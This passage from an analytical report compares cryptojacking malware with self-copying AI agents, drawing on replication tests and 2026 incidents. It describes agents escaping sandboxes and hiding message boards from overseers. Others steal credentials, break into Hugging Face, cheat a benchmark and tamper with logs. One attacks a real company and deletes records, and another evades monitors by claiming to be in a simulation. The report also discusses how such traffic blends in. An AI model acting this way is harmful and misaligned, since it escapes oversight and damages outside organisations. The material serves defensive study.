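The calculation Monero miners perform is harder to get around, because the whole network has to accept the answers. Monero changed it three times during the study to discourage people from building specialised mining chips. Each time, honest miners only had to update their software, while criminals had to update it on every hijacked machine or pay for access to new ones.

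| Date of the change | Campaigns still active afterwards, out of 2,235 | Still active among the 15 that earned most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 April 2018 | 27.6% | 5 |
| 18 October 2018 | 10.7% | 5 |
| 9 March 2019 | 3.5% | 2 |

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil write that about 72%, 89% and 96% of campaigns stopped at the three changes. These percentages are cumulative shares of all the campaigns in the study, not shares of those still running at each change. About 61% of the campaigns still active after the April change had stopped by the October one, and about 67% of those still active after October had stopped by March.

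Those losses are still large, but the new calculation did not cause all of them. Some campaigns would have ended anyway, and others may only have been slow to update, since the data stop a month after the last change. Monero's price was also collapsing, which gave criminals another reason to quit.

The changes also stopped a smaller share of the biggest earners than of campaigns overall. Five of the top 15 campaigns survived the April change, and all five also survived the October one. Their operators could evidently update their machines and earned enough to make updating worthwhile.

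A campaign could stop earning and still remain on its victims' machines. Many miners kept running the old calculation after the change, using victims' electricity to produce answers that the network rejected.

### Coinhive's closure

Coinhive made mining simpler by giving website owners a script that mined Monero in their visitors' browsers. It kept 30% of the coins. Criminals put the script on hacked websites, and by March 2018 many security companies ranked Coinhive as the top threat to internet users, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019).

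Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019. In its closing statement, quoted by Tripwire, the company said mining was no longer economically viable. Its users' mining power had dropped by more than half after the previous change to Monero's calculation, the coin had lost over 85% of its value in a year, and the next change was due the following day. The closure was partly caused by the same changes that hurt the malware campaigns, so it isn't entirely separate evidence.

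About eight months after Coinhive shut, Varlioglu and colleagues revisited 2,770 websites that an earlier study had caught mining. Only 24, or about 1%, were still mining. The drop can't all be credited to the closure, because the earlier study dates from 2018 and many sites could have removed their miners before Coinhive shut.

Coinhive's shutdown had its clearest effect on sites that nobody had cleaned. About 300 of the 2,770 sites were still trying to load the script from Coinhive's dead servers and had stopped mining only because the company was gone. In a closer check of 500 sites, 344 no longer had a mining script, 92 were offline, 58 still had Coinhive's script and 6 were running other miners.

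The 24 active sites used eight different mining scripts, which the researchers then found on 632 websites. Some of these websites may have switched from Coinhive, while others may have been using its competitors all along. Hacked routers were also still serving miners to connected devices. Malwarebytes' *Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era* (2019) still found several hundred such routers in May, although the number had greatly decreased.

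### Arrests and seizures

Arrests should work best when a campaign depends on one person, as Charles Parks's did. It is harder to show that arrests have stopped larger groups or self-spreading malware. Varlioglu and colleagues mention that Japanese police arrested 16 people suspected of cryptojacking in 2018, but we don't know how much mining the arrests prevented. Shai-Hulud attacks continued after the TeamPCP arrests.

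Police can also seize the servers and domain names that criminals use to control infected machines. On 12 November 2026, in the latest round of Operation Endgame, police announced that they had seized 235 servers and 257 domain names used by three criminal services, according to Shadowserver (2026), a security organisation that helped. They also recovered 6.4 million stolen credentials, so defenders can now warn the owners. It is too early to know whether the services will return.

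Seizing control servers can cut off the criminals but leave the malware on infected devices. In December 2024, the German government seized the control servers of BADBOX, malware that infects some devices before customers buy them. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reports that Shadowserver has since redirected traffic from nearly 3 million infected devices to its own servers.

### Conficker

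Each computer infected with the Conficker worm tried to contact 250 new web addresses a day for instructions. The worm's makers could send instructions by registering any one of these addresses, so defenders had to block them all. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers did so almost every day, but two mistakes in March let the makers update some of the machines. The makers eventually abandoned the worm.

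But the worm did not need instructions to spread. It kept finding vulnerable computers until around the end of 2010, nearly two years after defenders began seizing its addresses. Asghari and colleagues think it stopped growing because it had run out of new machines to infect. The decline began before mid-2011, when police arrested several people linked to the worm.

Conficker infections declined slowly. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Germany, Japan, Australia and several other countries had set up national programmes to help owners clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous.

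Conficker's copies did not need the web addresses that its makers depended on. Cutting off a shared dependency can end a campaign if the malware needs it to spread, or if the operator needs it to make money and gives up without it. It won't end the campaign if the operator can easily replace the dependency, as miners did with their pools. An AI agent that needed nothing from outside once it was running would be more like Conficker than like a miner.

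Trend Micro detected the Conficker worm more than 20,000 times a month throughout 2016 and 2017. According to *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026), it was still spreading in July 2026 through industrial networks, where some computers are too old to run modern antivirus software and too important to switch off. Carhart writes in *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) that it is not uncommon to find 10 to 70 different worms in one such network.

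Customers sometimes call Dragos, the industrial-security company where Carhart and Hoff work, only after a second or third clean-up has failed. Often a contractor has brought the worm back by plugging an infected device into a network that was clean but still vulnerable.

The same networks also contain WannaCry, a ransomware worm from 2017 with a built-in off switch. Before spreading, it checks a particular web address and stops if it gets an answer. A researcher registered that address the same year, which slowed the worm across the internet. But on an industrial network with no internet connection, the worm can't reach the address, so it keeps spreading.

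## How would an AI agent copying itself differ from a coin miner?

A coin miner is a small program that runs on almost any computer. An AI agent that carries its own weights is thousands of times larger and needs scarce hardware, so defenders have a better chance of noticing it when it arrives. Once running, it may be harder to spot than a miner, because it doesn't contact a mining pool and its activity resembles ordinary AI work. An agent that copies only its program, and calls a model run by a company, is also small, and that company is best placed to notice it.

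Most of the evidence on how well AI agents copy themselves comes from five sets of tests in 2025 and 2026. None of the tests included a defender who tried to stop the AI.

### What the tests found

In RepliBench, the AI Security Institute tested each part of self-replication separately in 2025, using simulated cloud providers and payment services where possible. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. Models were good at renting suitable machines and sending cryptocurrency, but they all failed to get past an identity check and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are useful mainly as a baseline.

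Researchers at Fudan University tested the copying from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They gave 32 AI systems access to a second machine and asked each one, in ten separate trials, to set up a working copy of itself there. Eleven of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The machines were containers on a single server, and the systems did not have to find a security flaw to get in.

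Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the break-in in May 2026. Each AI had to exploit a flaw in a web application, find login details there and install a working model on the machine behind it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81%), not counting four runs in which it refused. It installed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B rather than itself, because Claude has no access to its own weights. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude can break in and set up a model, which is only part of copying itself.

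Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model whose weights anyone can download, did copy itself in 33% of its attempts (16 of 48), again leaving out refusals. In a separate run, it started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the US, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The next month, a team led from the University of Toronto released *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about a worm that plans its own attacks. The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. This is slow for a worm. In Unit 42's simulation, Graboid reached 1,400 machines in about an hour, but all of Graboid's targets had the same weakness,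 whereas the Toronto worm had to work out a different attack for almost every machine.

Anthropic's experiments, published in October 2026, focused on cheap household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman also planted a worm on one of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

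In that last test, the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to hold it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The worm put a small working model on each device, but the devices lacked some of what was needed to continue the attack.

| Test | The AI's task | Result | Defences on the targets |
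| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RepliBench, 2025 | Separate parts of the job | Best model above 50% in 15 of 20 groups | Security around the weights in one group |
| Fudan, 2025 | Copy itself to a machine it could already reach | 11 of 32 systems succeeded | None reported |
| Palisade, May 2026 | Break in and install a model | 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 (installing Qwen), 33% for Qwen3.6-27B (copying itself) | None |
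| Toronto, June 2026 | Spread through 33 machines | Copies on 61.8% of the network | Ordinary logs, which nobody acted on |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Spread through eight imitation devices | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in 4 of 5 trials | None, and no login needed |

### Hardware, size and start-up time

| | Coin miner | Weight-copying agent | Agent-copying agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What has to move | Typically a few megabytes | About 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B | About 50 kilobytes, plus any notes |
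| Hardware | Almost any processor | One or two data-centre GPUs in Palisade's tests | A small ordinary server |
| Time to start | Under 10 minutes from first access, in the AWS campaign of November 2025 | 30 to 60 minutes, including the break-in | Seconds to upload, then set-up |
| Outside contact while running | Mining pool | None required | Model provider |

The difference in start-up time is much smaller than the difference in size. Copying 119 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about 16 minutes, a short delay for an intruder who expects to stay for days. But the transfer is a conspicuous event that defenders can look for, and installing a miner involves nothing comparable.

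Hardware is a more serious limit. A weight-copying agent that tried to rent new machines with a stolen credential would run into the GPU quotas described earlier. It might also face a GPU shortage, as the AI-assisted intruder did in November 2025. Hardware would limit the largest models most. Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At one byte per parameter, roughly the ratio for the Qwen files, 5 trillion parameters would take up 5 terabytes, enough to fill more than 60 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Palisade used.

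But quotas apply only to an intruder who rents machines. In the Palisade and Toronto tests, the AI took over machines that were already running, so no cloud provider had to approve anything. The number of reachable, poorly protected GPU machines limits this kind of spread. Air and colleagues think finding them would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they told the AI which machine to attack, so they did not test this.

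Of the five, only the Toronto tests give a success rate for each form of copying. Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy of the agent there 88% of the time. In a separate test on machines with GPUs, where it also had to set up its own model, it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The test conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but setting up a model evidently adds ways to fail.

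The worm also combined the two forms. Its copies on machines without a GPU sent their questions to a model running on a captured machine that had one. In the main runs, the researchers used their own pool of GPUs in place of those captured machines, so the reported speeds may be optimistic. If the design worked outside the laboratory, it would remove the main weakness of agent-copying, because no company could close the account. But if a defender found and removed every captured GPU machine, the remaining copies would be unable to plan their next move.

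The most extreme way to do without a data centre is to run the model on household devices. Anthropic's researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and have 4 gigabytes of memory. It ran at 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second. If working out one break-in took 100,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the boxes would need about three days. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over days, far more slowly than a conventional worm can spread among open machines.

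### Traces on the network and the bill

Unlike a miner, neither kind of AI agent has to run at full load all day or contact a mining pool, so blocklists of pool addresses would be useless against them.

Air and colleagues list the traces a weight-copying agent leaves: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new programs that serve an AI model, and scanning for other machines. They also explain why each could be hard to interpret. Companies that work with AI move large model files and start new model servers all the time. The agents in the tests also varied how they moved the files and set up each copy, so a rule written to catch one copy might miss the next. Sometimes, without anyone suggesting it, the agent fetched the weights from a public library of models instead of copying them from the previous machine. To a network monitor, this would look like an engineer downloading a popular model.

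The agent would find it difficult to hide its use of GPU memory. A model has to be loaded in that memory to answer quickly, and it normally takes up the space even when idle. An owner who uses the GPU for other work could suddenly find no room for it. A miner can be set to pause or slow down when the owner is busy, but an agent can't run on half a model. Owners are least likely to notice the missing memory on GPU machines they have paid for and forgotten.

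The effect on the bill depends on how the agent got its machine. New GPU machines are expensive, and the charge should be obvious to anyone who checks the bill of an account that has never used one. The GPU machine that the November 2025 intruder managed to start would have cost almost $800 a day. If the agent moves onto a machine the customer already rents around the clock, the bill hardly changes. A miner on that machine would hardly change the bill either, but its full load would still be visible.

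When an AI agent copies itself, two companies each hold part of the evidence. To the hosting company, the agent looks like any other small web application. The model provider can read the agent's requests, but it may not know what kind of machine sent them or whether the machine's owner agreed. If the agent uses a stolen model account, as in LLMjacking, the account's owner gets the bill and may not notice the charges if the agent keeps its usage low.

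Which of the three is easiest to detect therefore depends on who the defender is. A cloud provider would probably find a weight-copying agent that rents GPUs easier to detect than a miner, and an agent-copying one harder. A model provider would never see a miner or a self-sufficient weight-copying agent, but every action an agent-copying system plans would pass through its computers.

### Does an AI agent need income?

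Neither a miner nor an AI agent has to pay to run on a stolen machine. But a mining campaign exists to make money, so its operators tend to give up when it becomes unprofitable, as many did when Monero's price fell and its mining algorithm changed. Criminals who ran an AI worm for profit might give up for similar reasons. An agent copying itself for its own purposes would not have this reason to stop, so defenders would lose one of the few things that have shrunk mining campaigns on a large scale.

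An agent that wanted to rent machines honestly would need money. Air and colleagues put the rent at $1 to $2 an hour for the single GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needs, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month for each copy. Mining would not cover that. In the two cases described at the start, thieves used between $3.50 and $53 of computing for each dollar they mined, so a copy that spent all its time mining would earn between 2% and 29% of its rent. An AI could still mine on stolen machines as a sideline. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent, built by researchers linked to Alibaba, that mined cryptocurrency without permission.

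Other work might pay an agent better than mining. In RepliBench, models had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed identity checks, which would have kept them out of ordinary banking, but the AI Security Institute expected that to change as image generation improved. Cryptocurrency avoids some of those checks. For now, stealing cloud access looks easier for an agent than paying for it, as it is for miners, and an agent that did so would face the existing defences against stolen credentials.

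### What happens when something blocks the way?

Mining scripts can adapt a little. The November 2025 scripts checked each account's quota and permissions before they started machines. But somebody had planned those checks in advance, and a person had to respond to any new defence. For example, operators moved to new pools after a ban, and the people behind ChainDrop had to register a new address for stolen data.

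The tests provide fairly direct evidence that an AI agent could do some of this work by itself. When the Toronto worm's first approach to a machine failed, it tried others, and if one copy gave up, another would try later with a different plan. Only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but it eventually controlled almost three-quarters of the network. It sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a security control, although the researchers had not told it to improve itself.

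The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model's training ended. When given the published advisories, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to exploit three such flaws. One was in marimo, where the agent-led intrusion of May 2026 also began. A conventional worm can exploit only the flaws its makers programmed it to use, so owners can stop it by installing a single update.

Copies can learn from each other too. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies, and the success rate for setting up the model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan. The notes would also help investigators, since one captured copy might hold a written account of what had worked elsewhere.

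Adaptability should help most against defences that block a particular route, such as a rule that forbids certain requests or an update that fixes one flaw, and much less against those that remove what every route needs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that dividing up networks, cancelling credentials, isolating machines and installing updates would all still interrupt the Toronto worm's spread.

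AI agents can also fail in ways that miners don't. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 first-stage runs and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. These refusals are weak protection, because they were inconsistent and anyone with an open-weight model can train them away. The agents also lost track of long tasks, hallucinated security flaws and made simple mistakes in their attack code. If anyone is monitoring the targeted systems, each failed attempt gives them another chance to notice the attack.

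### Were the targets too easy?

Critics of these tests mainly object that the researchers chose weak targets that nobody was guarding, and that on a real network somebody would notice such large files being transferred.

The test targets were clearly easier to attack than real systems usually are, as the researchers acknowledge. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none had antivirus software. Palisade's web applications stored login details for the server behind them, which real ones rarely do. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's view that strong defences would stop most attempts immediately. Anthropic's imitation devices had an opening that required no login, and its researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success.

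Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized Anthropic's work more strongly. He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the AI programs and that the instructions told them to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, in a post quoted by Nolan. He is right that the test can't show whether a model would try to spread unprompted, but it was a test of ability, so it makes sense to tell the model what to do.

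Weak targets also exist outside tests. Graboid and TeamTNT's worm both spread among real machines that accepted commands without a password, so a test on machines with no login shows roughly what an AI could do among computers like those. The test doesn't measure how many of them have a GPU, which matters more for an agent that copies its own weights than how clever the agent is.

Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, makes the second objection in Live Science. "Replicating a full LLM is not like copying a small worm across a network," he says, and he thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources for copying itself to be feasible. This is convincing for the largest models, which would need dozens of GPUs in one place. Outsiders can't download their weights, so a model would first have to get its own weights out of the company that made it. In RepliBench, the 2025 models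 struggled to do that against the more realistic defences.

The usual reply is that small models need far less hardware and are improving quickly. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33% of the time and Qwen3.5-122B 19%, although the smaller model had less than a quarter of the parameters and used one GPU instead of two. The smaller model was from a newer generation, which seems to have mattered more than size. Of two models with 35 billion parameters, the one from the older generation scored 0% and the one from the newer generation 13%. Among the largest models, the success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

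This reply answers the claim that the files will always be too big, but it is weaker against the point about defenders, because all of the rising scores come from unguarded machines. The rise from 6% to 81% shows that models have become much better at finishing a long job. Stronger models are probably also better at avoiding notice, but none of the five tests measured that. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have made their worm harder to detect.

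The objection that a model's files are too large to copy unnoticed is strongest for computers that couldn't run the model. A hundred gigabytes arriving at an accountant's computer should set off an alarm, but the machines that can run the model are mostly in organisations that work with AI, where files of that size arrive every week. To spot the copy, a defender there would have to know which transfers the staff had started, and the record on miners suggests that many cloud customers don't even know which machines they are running.

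Household devices usually have no defender. Few people check what their TV box is doing, and the BADBOX malware reached millions of devices, some before they were sold. Anthropic's researchers want such devices to be harder to break into, but they also advise preparing for a world in which self-copying AI systems "are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Conficker lasted for years on neglected computers after its makers abandoned it, even though it could not work out new methods.

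## What happened when AI agents broke into other organisations' cloud systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Hugging Face cut them off after about two and a half days, but OpenAI took another week to find out that the intruders were its own agents.

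Unlike the laboratory tests of self-copying, which had no defenders, the July incident involved two companies with security staff. It provides some of the first figures for how long AI agents can work in other people's systems before anyone stops them. Across this and similar incidents at Anthropic, that time ranged from days to months, much as it does for human intruders. None of the published accounts describes an agent setting up a lasting copy of itself outside its developer's control, so the developers could end these incidents by switching off the models.

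### OpenAI's early warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents could get ready-made code from a software store inside OpenAI, and they used this store to get out of the sandbox.

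According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, the problem began in May, when agents working on other tasks started leaving notes for each other in the store. The notes grew into a shared message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. An alert the next day led responders to the test, and they saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The test ran for another week, until the agents overloaded the store, which crashed late on 4 July.

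This time responders found evidence of the takeover. They took the store offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem, and that the new board used a completely different mechanism.

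The clean-up could not remove what the model had learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the second board ran a model trained while the first board was in use. When a company deletes a cryptominer, the criminals keep any knowledge they have of how to get back in. In this case, some of that knowledge was probably in the model's weights, so every new agent running the model started with it.

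In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) writes that OpenAI overlooked or did not act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. In June, responders knew about the activity less than 28 hours after the agents took control of the store. It took eight more days to take the store offline, mainly because the people who saw the activity did not think it serious enough to stop the test.

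### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. OpenAI found that 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

Like cryptojackers, the agents made heavy use of credentials that other people had leaked, and they decided to look for them without being asked. On 9 July an agent found a login for an outside storage service in a public archive, and 45 minutes later agents were storing files on that service. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. The agents were not especially fast, since the thieves in CyberDesserts' experiment usually tried a stolen key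 within two minutes.

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the agents obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's own machines. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07. OpenAI says they went from a single machine to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a set-up mistake allowed one stolen credential to give the agents administrator rights on several clusters at 22:43, about six and a half hours after that first command.

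Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days. The busiest day, 11 July, had 7,677, or about five a minute. EleKtra-Leak's mining software made more than 400 requests in seven minutes, over ten times that rate, although actions and requests are not quite equivalent. The agents were more unusual for their persistence than for their speed. Most of their attempts failed, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Defenders had to pick out the few successful steps from thousands of failures.

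Some of the agents' behaviour looked cautious. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that every destructive request the agent made to a cloud service used an option that only simulates the request. He took this as a sign that it wasn't trying to break things. However, the miners of November 2025 used a similar option to test their permissions before they started mining. A defender could not have told from such requests alone whether the sender was being careful or preparing to attack.

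### When did Hugging Face notice?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion by linking several of them. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary of the later timeline says when the first alert fired or when a person first acted on it.

The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security staff had cut their network access. The staff had therefore responded within 58 hours of the agents first obtaining secrets from the company's machines. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that week began on Monday, the agents had the whole weekend to work, and the company took between about 43 and 58 hours to detect them.

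Alerts may have fired before then. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but Hugging Face failed to raise their priority. noze also says nobody linked the signals during the attack, which conflicts with Hugging Face's statement that linking them revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face is the more direct source, and its staff cut the agents off while they were still working, so it probably did link the signals during the attack, but late.

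The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days. The agents had encoded the data they stole, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. If responders had cancelled only those, the agents could have used the rest to get back in.

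### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which AI model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, agents in other tests, some running a different unreleased model, attacked OpenAI's own systems. They found a key and tools that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. The key was probably one that agents had stolen on 13 July. Because it still worked, the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running. Many leaked credentials keep working for years, so a new copy of a self-copying agent could inherit access in the same way from copies that defenders had already removed.

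An alert at 12:03 UTC that day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests, which responders began doing at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's systems and created another administrator account. They gained this additional access even though a response on the same Sunday afternoon would be quick for most intrusions.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

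Hugging Face knew what the intruders had done but not who was running them. OpenAI had the agents' records but hadn't noticed that they showed an attack on another company. According to OpenAI, the activity that set off the alert on 19 July was not part of that attack. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the agents to the attack, unless Hugging Face had followed up the server name first.

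OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to study the agents' behaviour. They spent a total of six days at the company on behalf of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message channel. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says the attempts it saw did not change the logs its monitors read.

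OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert and the response after 19 July, so the account of how OpenAI handled them comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Switching the models off

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July it had reports that everything using the main model or closely related models had shut down. On 29 July it found and stopped one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family.

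This checkpoint was getting little use, and nothing suggests that it was misbehaving or hidden on purpose. OpenAI still needed ten days from the alert to find and stop every version on its own computers.

| From | To | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents take control of OpenAI's software store, 26 June | First alert about it, 27 June | Less than 28 hours |
| First alert, 27 June | OpenAI takes the store offline, 5 July | 8 days |
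| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | OpenAI's decisive alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Agents obtain secrets from a Hugging Face machine, 11 July | Last recorded action, after staff cut access, 13 July | 2.4 days |
| Last recorded action in the Hugging Face attack, 13 July | The companies link the attack to OpenAI, 20 July | About 7 days |
| Decisive alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 5.5 hours |
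| Decisive alert, 19 July | Reports that the models' workloads had stopped, 23 July | About 4 days |
| Decisive alert, 19 July | Last checkpoint stopped, 29 July | About 10 days |

Hugging Face's 2.4 days and OpenAI's 11.5 are close to the 3 to 14 days typical for human intruders. But almost 54 days passed between the first forbidden internet access on 26 May and the decisive alert, although some OpenAI staff had seen part of the activity much earlier.

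OpenAI has since added a system that monitors the models' written reasoning. The company says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that judgement about its own system after the fact. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, so OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if the staff who are alerted don't respond quickly.

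Governments have begun to prepare for such incidents. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling rogue AI agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

### The incidents Anthropic found in old records

Detection took much longer in at least one of four incidents at Anthropic. In each, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

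Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did and wrote. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across relevant transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious.

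The January incident therefore went unrecognised for six to eight months. Yet each run in the four incidents involved only 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the model had stopped long before Anthropic knew what it had done. Anthropic could reconstruct the incident because it had kept the transcripts. By August, a victim might already have deleted its own logs. If an agent ran on someone else's machine with its own copy of the weights, its developer would have no transcripts to search.

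The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The method resembles the one used in the npm attacks, but Anthropic does not say the package spread by itself.

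Mythos 5 also had trouble paying for things. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a suitable free email service.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

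Anthropic tested whether its current monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The live monitors caught them reliably, but the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. An agent's written account of what it is doing can be wrong, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to monitor reasoning.

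### Meta, Google and Alibaba

The problem is not confined to two companies. Meta and Google have both confirmed that their models got into real companies' systems during tests.

ROME, the experimental agent linked to Alibaba, came closer to cryptojacking. It mined cryptocurrency without permission during its training, presumably on its developers' own computers. If so, it misused computers it already had access to and did not need to break into anyone's account.

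### Did any agent leave a copy behind?

The models that decided what to do next ran on OpenAI's computers throughout the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI, the program that its agents installed at Hugging Face only fetched commands and sent back results. Some descriptions still make the attack sound like self-replication. Hugging Face wrote of control channels that moved themselves between public services, and noze describes a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 of its machines.

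The arrangement resembled ordinary malware controlled by a remote operator, except that the operator was a group of AI agents. It was neither weight-copying nor agent-copying replication. Once OpenAI stopped the models, any program still running on an outside machine would have had no operator.

The agents also kept the attack going without a permanent copy of themselves. Hugging Face found that the agent used short-lived environments that each started from scratch, and that it rebuilt its tools each time. Stored files and messages gave later agents much of what they needed, so no single agent had to survive for long, and deleting one environment did little to stop the attack.

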